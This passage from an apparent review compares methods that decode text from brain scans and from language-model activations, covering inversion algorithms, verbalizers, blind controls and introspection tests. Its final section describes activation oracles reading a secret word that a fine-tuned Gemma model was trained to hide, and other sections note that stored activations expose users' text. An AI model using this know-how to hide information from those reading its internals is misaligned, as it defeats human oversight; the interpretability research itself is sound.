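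Horikawa located each person's language areas with separate scans, in which they read sentences and listened to speech, and then removed those voxels from the decoder. Accuracy at identifying watched clips stayed at almost 50 percent, and accuracy for recalled clips fell only slightly. A decoder that used only the language network did much worse. The captions therefore don't depend on activity in the classic language areas. But words also evoke activity elsewhere in the brain, so participants may still have been describing the clips to themselves.

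On the project's website, *Mind Captioning*, Horikawa also argues that the method shouldn't be called language decoding because it writes in English, while all six participants were native speakers of Japanese. The English output shows little about how they were thinking, because the decoder learned to map their scans to the features of English captions. It would write English whether a participant was picturing the scene or silently describing it in Japanese.

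The training captions also limit what the decoder can report. The workers who wrote them were told to describe what was visible, so the output rarely mentions emotions or impressions, whatever the participant felt. *MindAlign* (2026), a study of inner speech, states that mind captioning produces generic scene descriptions and doesn't recover the language that people generate in their heads. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and says that its text reflects prior knowledge of the world as well as information from the brain. He told Orie, in *Scientist turns people’s mental images into text using ‘mind-captioning’ technology*, that it is "not so accurate for practical use".

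### Does the sentence structure come from the brain?

A list such as "person, waterfall, jump" might be enough to identify a clip. Horikawa makes the stronger claim that the brain features also contain the relationships between these elements, such as who is doing what to whom. If so, the word order of the captions should come mainly from the scan. He tested this in several ways.

He began by shuffling the words of the finished captions. The shuffled versions still identified clips fairly well, which confirms that much of the information is in the vocabulary. But they were less accurate than the originals, even when he shuffled only the nouns or used the most fluent of up to 1,000 shuffled versions, so word order also adds information about the clip. That order could still come from RoBERTa, because once a draft contains "man", "horse" and "rides", a model trained on ordinary English will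 probably put them in the right order without information from the brain.

Horikawa therefore compared the shuffled captions with the features decoded from the scan. The original captions matched these features better than any version with all the words shuffled, and ranked in the top 0.001 percent against versions with only the nouns shuffled. The decoded features clearly match one word order better than others, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret because the search had already selected the original captions for their match to these same features.

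The next test used the same scans but trained new decoders on the features of shuffled captions. The search then produced jumbled text, with many of the right words in no sensible order. This is good evidence that RoBERTa does not produce proper sentences regardless of the target. But since only the training captions had changed, at least some of the sentence structure must come from what the decoder learned about captions. Horikawa accepts that the training text shapes the output in this way.

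In another test, an untrained model replaced RoBERTa and proposed words at random, and the captions were much worse. This shows that the search needs sensible suggestions to make much progress in 100 rounds, since RoBERTa's vocabulary has more than 50,000 entries and each blank gets only five tries. The test doesn't show whether those suggestions also add structure that the scan lacks.

Together, the tests rule out the simplest worry, that a language model is writing fluent sentences around a few decoded words. They don't rule out that the decoder infers who did what to whom from patterns in its training captions. Suppose a scan reveals a dog, a man and a bite, but not who bit whom. If dogs do the biting in the training captions, the linear decoder could predict features close to those of "a dog bites a man". That caption would be grammatical and would match the decoded features better than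 "a man bites a dog". It would also usually be correct, because the test clips show ordinary scenes too.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of clips in which the same people or animals swap roles, including unlikely scenes such as a man biting a dog. Horikawa's clips came from the web and were not designed for such comparisons. He calls such experiments a critical next step.

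### Running the search on a language model's own features

Horikawa also tested the search without brain data. He computed the DeBERTa features of a human-written caption and used them as the target. The search started from the same empty placeholder and had access only to the features, not the caption.

After enough rounds, the method recovered the original captions. An exact match gave a correlation of 1.0, and leaving out a word or changing the order lowered the correlation noticeably. In an interview with Dolan (*Mind captioning*, 2025), Horikawa recalled being surprised when he first saw the original text build up step by step from its features.

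This test shows that the DeBERTa features retain the wording and order of a short caption, even when averaged over its tokens, and that the search can find that caption when the features are exact. Errors in the captions decoded from brain activity must therefore come largely from the earlier steps, where the scan is noisy, the linear decoder is imperfect, and the training features blend 20 different captions.

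The test also applies half of a brain decoder directly to the activations of a language model. It needs no training examples that pair activations with descriptions, because the researcher only runs the model on each draft and compares the resulting features with the target. If the score shows that a draft reproduces the target features exactly, the researcher knows that the search has succeeded. Brain decoding lacks this check because the features decoded from a scan are noisy and may not match any sentence.

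The search had trouble with long captions and with captions whose words were in random order. Horikawa attributes this to the search changing only a few tokens at a time and to RoBERTa's remaining bias towards normal text. A length penalty like the one used for the scans would also work against long captions. These failures matter because language models often process long documents, computer code and garbled text. The search is least reliable on such inputs, and when it fails it may produce more ordinary text than the model was given.

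The target in this test was also unusually informative because it combined every layer of DeBERTa and every token of a short sentence. Researchers who study a chatbot often want to interpret a single activation, from one layer at one token, which may not contain enough information to reconstruct the whole text.

The test did not use the other half of the decoder, the linear map, because DeBERTa computed both the target and the features of each draft. Researchers already use linear maps, called probes, to read language models, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes and neuroscientists' decoding models as the same tool. One could train such a map from a chatbot's activations to DeBERTa features and then run the search. But someone would first have to write descriptions of what the activations mean, and the decoder would learn the patterns in those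 descriptions, as it did with the video captions.

Even a perfect search would recover only the text that the model read, which its developers can normally look up. Later methods recover that text exactly. Researchers usually want to know what the model worked out from the text, and the search does not describe this. Given Gemma's activations for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a successful search would return the prompt itself, without mentioning a spider.

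## Recovering a model's input text from its activations

Unlike a brain decoder, a search on a language model can test each candidate text exactly by running it through the network. A match always identifies the original text only if the function from texts to activations is injective, meaning that no two texts produce the same activation.

### Can two texts share an activation?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give a decoder-only transformer different activations at the last token. In this design, which most chatbots use, each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The result is not obvious, because several parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the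 same result for a vector and for that vector doubled.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Smooth nonlinearities such as GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a sharp corner at zero.

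For the proof, take two different prompts, s and s′, and write r(s; θ) for the last-token activation of s under the weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when d is zero. Because d is real-analytic, it is zero either for all possible weights or only on a set of measure zero. For example, if the model had a single weight w and d were (w² − 2)², the prompts would collide only at w = ±√2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value.

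One set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations is enough to show that d is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's vector straight through the network. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the combined collision sets for all pairs also have measure zero. Training does not change this, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero.

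The theorem applies only to inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible over arbitrary input vectors, and that vectors chosen to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original input. Someone could also deliberately make two different inputs produce the same activations by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

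Real computers also store weights with limited precision, so "probability zero" does not strictly apply to real models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats the theorem as an idealisation and notes that the proof does not cover common training practices such as clipping large gradients. So whether actual models have collisions is partly an empirical question.

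Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose activations are less than 0.000001 apart, among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions in any layer of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The researchers then added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions.

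In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia extracts in front of the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last-token activations all differed, so an activation can hold far more information than the next word.

### SipIt, which recovers one token at a time

The same paper introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every token position in one layer. It relies on each activation depending only on the tokens up to that position.

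Suppose a prompt begins "The spider". SipIt runs single tokens through the model and compares each resulting activation with the one recorded at the first position. Once "The" matches, it keeps that token and tries "The" followed by other tokens until "The spider" reproduces the activation at the second position. It continues this way to the end of the prompt.

For a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this saves an enormous amount of work:

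| Search | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| All possible ten-token prompts | 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷ |
| SipIt, worst case | 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 |
| SipIt, trying tokens in random order (average) | about 250,000 |
| SipIt, with guidance from gradients (average) | about 1,100 |

The last row assumes that SipIt checks 0.22 percent of the vocabulary per token, about the average that Nikolaou and colleagues measured on two larger models. To guide the search, SipIt puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and calculates how to change that vector to bring the model's activation closer to the recorded one. It then tries the untested token whose vector is nearest to the adjusted one. This guidance affects only the search's speed, because SipIt accepts a token only if its activation matches the recorded one.

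On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, and in a separate test SipIt recovered random strings faster than ordinary sentences. Unlike Horikawa's search, SipIt uses no language prior, so it doesn't tend to replace odd text with more likely text.

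Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran SipIt on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered 100 percent of them. Their own method adjusts the vector for much longer before choosing a token. It recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly in its basic setting, and 97.5 percent with more steps and a longer list of candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. The program could detect these errors without the original prompt, because a wrong token left a mismatch many orders of magnitude larger than rounding error.

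SipIt also tolerates some error in the recorded activations. If Δ is the distance between the two closest candidate activations at a position, recovery works as long as the error is smaller than Δ/2. Differences in number format can take up much of this margin. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran a small model, TinyLlama, in two common 16-bit formats and found that the activations differed by 0.002 at the bottom of the network and 0.92 at the top. The difference at the top is larger than the distance of 0.62 between the closest prompts in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests running the candidates in the same format as the original prompt.

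Coarser rounding can destroy the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. When von Strauss rounded the stored activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 8 bits, no two prompts ended up with the same activation, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did, mainly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights seems to do less harm. SipIt recovered all the test prompts from two models with 4-bit weights, presumably because a model with rounded weights still gives each prompt its own activation.

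These results matter most for privacy, since researchers who study a model usually have its input already. A company that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling its users' text, even if it never saves the text itself.

### Recovering text from a single activation

SipIt needs the activations at every position. With only the last position's activations, it cannot confirm each token before moving on to the next, so it has to check whole prompts. The theorem implies that only one prompt matches those activations, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of finding it to future work. Other researchers have trained models to guess the text instead.

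An early success was vec2text, which recovers a passage from its text embedding, the single vector that search systems use to represent it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes how one model was trained to guess the passage from its embedding and another to correct the guess. In each round, the program embeds the current guess and gives the corrector the guess, its embedding, the original embedding and the difference between the two. Like the story decoder, vec2text compares what a candidate text would produce with what was recorded, but it learns how to revise the whole text.

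Vec2text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, it exactly recovered 41 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, and 92 percent when it kept several candidates at each round. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered at most 61 percent of passages of about 32 tokens and 8 percent of longer ones, which averaged 81 tokens. Adding a small amount of random noise to each embedding reduced one reconstruction score to 13 percent of its original value.

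An embedding model learns to summarise a passage, while a chatbot's last activation mainly has to support the next prediction. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a text they could recover from such an activation. They trained an adapter, a small network that converts the activation into input vectors for a second language model, which then writes the text. This method recovered roughly half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. A score for matching words fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, although the general topic was preserved much better.

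They also adapted vec2text to the same task. Fifty rounds of correction did not improve its first guesses on Wikipedia passages, perhaps because the difference between two activations reveals little about which words to change.

The errors resemble those of the brain decoders. Given the activation from a passage introducing a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, the inverter produced text about 14 films submitted to the 80th. It recovered the kind of article and its sentence structure but filled in plausible numbers. Performance collapsed when the researchers trained the system on activations paired with unrelated texts, so the activation did contribute. As with the story decoder, though, this control does not show where a particular detail came from.

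### Writing out the text before answering questions

Most of the newer methods use a verbalizer, a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. If a verbalizer gives a wrong name, it is hard to tell whether it failed to extract the right one or guessed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates extracting information from answering questions in a method called Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO). An inverter first writes a text from the last-token activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only that text, which a person can also read.

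The inverter begins by learning to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens. This training treats every token as equally important, so a second stage rewards texts that preserve the main content. The inverter writes eight candidates for each activation, and the program scores each one by

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures whether the candidate supports a correct answer about the gist of the source, and D does the same for a specific detail. A measures how well the names and numbers match. The program picks a better and a worse candidate, and training makes the inverter more likely to write the better one. Further training on the better candidates alone barely helped, so the comparison seems to matter.

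Zhao and colleagues compared AVPO with three trained verbalizers on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Model that writes the text or answer | Gist | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
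| AVPO before preference training | Qwen3 4B | 0.346 | 0.433 | 0.389 |
| AVPO after four rounds | Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| AVPO after four rounds | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 |

A smaller model from a different family can therefore read Llama's activations about as well as Llama itself. However, the comparison favours AVPO, because Qwen3 32B scored the results and had also supplied the rewards for gist and detail during training. The verbalizers were not trained on rewards from that model. Preference training also made the texts longer and more repetitive. By the fourth round, 37 percent of the Qwen inverter's outputs were ones in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

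A test on unfamiliar material used a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge meaning. AVPO identified the intent of harmful requests with a score of 0.77, against 0.66 for the best verbalizer. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, AVPO invented a name in 10 percent of cases, while the verbalizers did so in 87 to 99 percent. AVPO gave the correct name in only 3 percent of cases, but omitting a name is less misleading than inventing one. It invented names even less often before preference training, in 6 percent of cases, so the improvement over the verbalizers probably comes from writing the text before answering questions.

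Preference training made some details less accurate. The share of correct answers about the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, the same as for a model that received no text. The rewards seldom covered such details, so training did little to keep them accurate.

### Why recoverable text can be hard to read

The theorem implies that a last-token activation identifies the entire prompt, but Rep2Text recovers only about half of a short prompt. The activation therefore probably still contains the missing words, but in a form the inverter has not learned to decode.

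A hash, or digital fingerprint of a file, is an extreme example of this. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and anyone who has the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash alone. Activations are much easier to read, as shown by how quickly SipIt's gradients lead it to the right token. However, injectivity alone guarantees only that different texts have different activations.

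Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe or an inverter fails, the cause is not missing information. If they are right, a successful readout is also weaker evidence that the model uses the information. Von Strauss extends the theorem to each layer, so under its assumptions every layer contains the whole prompt, whether or not the model uses it.

Layers differ in how easily an inverter can extract the text, and the best layer seems to depend on the method and the measure. Rep2Text recovered the most from Llama 3.1 8B at around layers 10 to 15 of 32, while AVPO generally improved with depth and did best on Llama at layer 31. One possible reason is that Rep2Text was scored mainly on exact wording and AVPO on correct answers about content, and content may become easier to extract in later layers. The two studies also used different texts and versions of Llama, which may explain part of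 the difference.

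## Control experiments that take the scan or the activations away

A decoder that contains a language model can produce plausible text whether or not the recording helps it. To test whether the recording helps, researchers run a blind control, in which they blank or remove the recording, run the decoder again and compare the scores. If the scores stay the same, the recording contributed nothing that the test could detect. When researchers apply the same control to a verbalizer, they remove the activations but leave the text that produced them, because anyone studying a language model normally has that text already.

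### A decoder that scores as well with a blank scan

Besides rebuilding the 2023 story decoder, Suvakovic and colleagues made fMRIFlamingo, which feeds scans directly into Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained new components around it. One component averages the voxels into 2,000 groups, and another compresses their activity into a fixed number of vectors. Extra attention layers let Llama use these vectors when it predicts a word. For each two-second image, the system predicts one word from the scan and the few words before it.

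The researchers expected Llama to rely too heavily on the preceding words, so they blanked half of the prompt's tokens during training to make it use the scan. They then asked the system to pick the correct next word from 100 candidates, using one participant's scans:

| Condition | Correct word ranked first |
|---|---|
| Scan and preceding words | 42.86% |
| Scan set to zero, preceding words kept | about 43% |
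| Scan kept, preceding words removed | about 0% |
| Guessing | 1% |

The system in the first row did just as well with no scan, so the preceding words account for its whole score. Without this control, the result would look like a clear success, since it is 43 times better than guessing.

Accuracy was slightly lower with the scan, which Suvakovic and colleagues take as evidence that the scan affects the output but is too noisy to help. The difference is too small to support this. The correct word was in the top ten 54.29 percent of the time, and both reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 35 trials. A test that small could miss a real contribution of several percentage points from the scan.

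Despite this result, the scans may still have contained information about the words, since the ridge regression decoder in the same paper recovered some of the story from another participant's scans. fMRIFlamingo probably failed partly because it assigns voxels to groups at random. Averaging unrelated voxels probably cancels some of the signal before it reaches Llama.

### Decoders trained on noise

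Similar problems had already appeared in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a system designed to reconstruct film reviews and Wikipedia sentences from the EEG of people reading them. A pretrained language model, BART, writes the text. The researchers trained one version on real EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each on both. The scores are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

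| Trained on | Tested on | Writing unaided | Given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |

The last column shows results with teacher forcing, in which the program gives the model the correct previous word at each step instead of the word the model produced. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. The original study of this system used teacher forcing for its reported scores. Without it, the version trained on real EEG turned a sentence from a film review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

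Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models in place of BART. One of them, T5, scored slightly higher with real EEG than with noise when writing unaided (16.6 against 15.5). The gap was smaller on a second combination of reading tasks (16.8 against 16.3). T5 therefore extracted little, if anything, from the EEG.

Training a decoder on noise instead of recordings is a more informative control than blanking the recording only at test time. A decoder might do badly on a blank scan because its training included none, so a drop in its score doesn't prove that it was using the scan. A decoder trained on noise can learn to do without the recording, and its score shows how well it can perform using only patterns in the text.

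*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still rely on teacher forcing because their output is too poor to assess without it.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Image generators can hide how weak a brain signal is in the same way. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) studied two systems that convert fMRI scans into caption and image features, then pass these to a generator. They shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and the picture the person had seen. One system still produced convincing results when they generated five images per scan and kept the best one.

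The original study of that system chose its images this way, keeping the one most similar to the true picture. This selection therefore adds information about the true picture that did not come from the brain.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested both systems on a dataset designed so that the test and training pictures shared no categories. The output still looked realistic but was much less accurate, and even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic images. An older method that does not use captions reproduced the pictures faithfully on both datasets, so the scans contained information that the newer systems did not use. The researchers conclude that these systems mostly sort a scan into a familiar category, and the generator makes up the rest.

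*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes how the output gradually moves towards the generator's typical image for the category as the brain data contribute less. The output still looks just as realistic, so realism is no evidence that a reconstruction is accurate.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) proposes a difficult identification test instead. With 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might identify the right one about 90 percent of the time, and a spurious one only about 1 percent of the time. The test works only if the decoder has no clues other than the scan. fMRIFlamingo also had 100 candidates, and it chose correctly 43 percent of the time without a scan. Researchers therefore need to measure a decoder's score without the recording rather than infer it from the number of candidates.

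### An EEG decoder that beats its control

*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result with a method that decodes only keywords from the EEG. For each word a person looks at, the decoder finds the closest match in a list of 100 keywords. It keeps the five matches with the highest confidence, in reading order. Llama 2 7B then writes a sentence using these keywords and similar sentences retrieved from the study's reading material. The decoder succeeds if the correct sentence is among the five closest to its output, out of 300 to 400 sentences.

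| Keywords given to the language model | Correct sentence in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% |
| Decoded from EEG | 67.6% |
| Taken from the correct sentence | 91.2% |

The language model and the retrieval step are the same in all three rows, so the improvement must come from the keywords. This is good evidence that the language prior alone does not produce the result. Decoding keywords rather than whole sentences also seems to help, since a model trained to decode sentences directly reached only 28.4 percent.

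The control has some gaps. If random keywords revealed nothing about the sentence, the right sentence should reach the top five only 1.3 to 1.7 percent of the time. It did so 12.3 percent of the time, which suggests that the random keywords still reveal something about the sentence, perhaps through their number. The control also randomises the keywords rather than the EEG, so it doesn't test the step from brain activity to keywords. Training the keyword decoder on noise, as Jo and colleagues did with theirs, would test that step.

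The task is also much easier than decoding an unknown sentence, because the program retrieves examples from the full set of sentences and can show Llama the correct one. Without retrieval or instructions to plan the sentence first, the success rate was 38.2 percent.

### How a verbalizer takes in an activation

Applying a blind control to a language model requires knowing how its activations reach the verbalizer. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert a single activation into the middle of the verbalizer's own computation:

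1. The target model reads a text, and the program copies the activation at the last token.
2. The verbalizer receives a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The country of origin for x".
3. At the position of x, the program replaces the verbalizer's activation with the copied one.
4. The verbalizer continues the prompt as if it had computed that activation itself.

Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, because both use the same directions for the same concepts. If the models differ, researchers first have to fit a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's activations to the other's.

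Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every token position in one layer. It also trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers. LIT gives the verbalizer much more information than Patchscopes does, since SipIt can recover the input exactly from the activations at all positions.

### A reader that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested LIT and Patchscopes on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate them. The target model reads text that mentions, for example, a country, a product or an athlete. The verbalizer then has to name the country's currency, the company behind the product or the athlete's sport. If the text is about the iPhone 4s, the correct answer is Apple.

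In the control, the researchers gave the verbalizer's underlying model the text and the question, but no activations. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each serving as both target and verbalizer. The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
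| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only reader on average. With Llama, LIT did better on questions about athletes, while the text-only reader did better on questions about food. The scoring also slightly favored LIT, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. LIT had been trained to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chatbot may use those tokens for an introduction.

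The Patchscopes score is less reliable. Its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers reran the same test with the work arranged differently across processors. They also scored it generously, inserting each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counting a question as correct if any of the outputs (32 for Llama) contained the answer. Patchscopes still fell well short of the text-only reader.

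These results don't prove that LIT ignores the activations. The text-only reader is the same model as the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the text, and even a perfect verbalizer might do no better. The control shows that these questions can't be used to distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that identifies the subject and answers from its own knowledge.

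Li and colleagues call information privileged if researchers can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by other means, such as prompting the model. By this standard, recovering the input is worth less for a language model than for a brain. A story decoder aims to recover what a person heard, but a verbalizer that recovers a language model's known input reveals nothing privileged. The verbalizer has to provide information beyond the input, such as a fact the model recalled or a conclusion it reached but did not write down.

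### Answering from a reconstructed text

A verbalizer never sees the target's input directly, but it could recover the text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Li and colleagues tested this possibility. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which answered the questions without access to the activations.

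Reconstructions from the activations at all positions were almost word for word, and the answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single activation, the inverter made the same kind of errors as Rep2Text, such as turning "Pizza Hut Park" into "the Emirates Stadium". Answers based on the best inverter's reconstructions still averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes when it was limited to the same layer and one attempt.

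The experiment shows that recovering the text would be enough to explain LIT's score, though LIT may not work this way internally. AVPO, described in the previous section, explicitly carries out the same two steps, so its high scores for gist and detail measure how well it recovers the input, not whether it can find privileged information.

### Text-only controls for self-reports

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses the same kind of control to challenge claims that language models can report their own internal states. It re-examines a study that sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, and the original researchers interpreted this as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

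Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the tokens' starting vectors, before the model had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version of the task, the researchers scrambled the data behind the labels so that the two groups of sentences no longer differed in meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label, so it had probably been sorting the sentences by their meaning.

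The researchers also looked at experiments in which a model reports whether someone has steered it by adding a vector for a concept, such as "sushi", to its activations. The input text cannot reveal this, so the test does require privileged information. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often detected the steering and rarely reported it when nothing had happened. But the models also reported steering when the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Even when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

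### Reading a model from another family

A verbalizer may answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations, and one way to separate the two sources is to use a different model as the verbalizer. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT. Ministral's average score was 0.08, compared with about 0.6 when Llama read its own activations and answered the same questions. For a text about paella, which comes from Spain, Llama answered the Balearic Islands, which the text mentioned, while Ministral answered Japan. Patchscopes showed no similar drop because its score in this setting was already only about 0.1.

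Ministral could still detect that an assistant was supposed to express itself artistically when the questions were like those in its training data. Li and colleagues accept that more training might have improved the factual answers. AVPO's results suggest this is possible, since its Qwen inverter read Llama's activations slightly better than its Llama inverter did.

Other researchers have found that models explain their own activations better than other models can, and have concluded that models have privileged access to themselves. Singh and colleagues argue that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already computes with the directions in its activations, whereas another model must first learn how they correspond to its own directions. They did not test this experimentally.

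The story decoder also did poorly on other people's brains until Tang and Huth added a converter. That failure isn't evidence about how well people know their own minds. Similarly, a verbalizer may do better on a copy of itself only because it needs no converter.

### When the target and the verbalizer know different facts

Li and colleagues also separated the two sources of knowledge by teaching the target model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other preferences. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained the target on these texts. In the test, the target read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to state the facts about that person.

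There were three versions of the dataset. In the plausible version, the facts suited the name. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts at random, and in the fantasy version they made up all the names and facts. These are LIT's scores for the country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer:

| Version | Example of what the target learned | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.72 |
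| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 |

The verbalizer was evidently guessing the country from the name. When the researchers used activations from the target trained on shuffled facts but scored the answers against the plausible facts, LIT's accuracy was 0.94. A user would have received confident descriptions that contradicted what the target had learned.

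Patchscopes seemed to do better on parts of the shuffled version, getting the favourite sport right 24 percent of the time and the favourite board game 27 percent. But it had 32 attempts at each question, and an ordinary Llama given the same number of attempts without any activations scored 19 percent on both. Most of the apparent success probably came from repeated guessing among a small number of common sports and games.

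The zero on the fantasy version is harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, because it completed sentences about these people with the right country 86 percent of the time. But reading a person's name may not make a model recall their country, in which case the activations would contain nothing for the verbalizer to find. Li and colleagues tested this with a linear probe on a larger set of 200 fantasy people. The probe got 18 to 38 percent of the facts right, with ten possible answers for each kind of fact. The activations therefore seem to contain some of the information, but perhaps not much.

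The reverse experiment avoids this uncertainty. The researchers taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer and had it read the activations of an ordinary Llama that had never learned them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but LIT gave the "correct" answer to 12 to 45 percent of questions, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but they are still false statements about the target.

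The wording of a question can also override the activations. In one example, the target model processed text about the reverse of a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. LIT correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked for the "monetary unit", but named the fifty-cent coin when asked for the "official currency". When the questioner insisted that the currency was the shekel, LIT answered that it was.

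Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently after reading the same text. If the verbalizer gives its own answer without the activations and the target's answer with them, the activations must have caused the change. The target's answer would not always count as privileged information under their definition, because a user could often get it by asking the target directly. The same is true of the facts in their invented biographies. A stronger test uses a secret that is absent from the text and that the target has learned not to reveal when asked.

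## Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used secrets of this kind to test a new type of verbalizer. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that researchers fine-tune to answer plain-language questions about the target's activations. LIT already worked in much the same way, but it was trained only on questions about a chatbot's instructions. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on a wider range of questions, hoping it would also handle ones unlike those in its training.

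### How a query works

One of their target models was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. To find the word, the program takes four steps:

1. The target model reads "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The program copies the activation at every token, from the layer halfway up the network.
2. The program writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one question mark per copied activation, and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"
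3. The oracle begins to process this prompt. After its second layer, the program adds one copied activation at each question mark.
4. The oracle completes the computation and writes an answer.

At the i-th of these placeholders, the program changes the oracle's own activation hᵢ to

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

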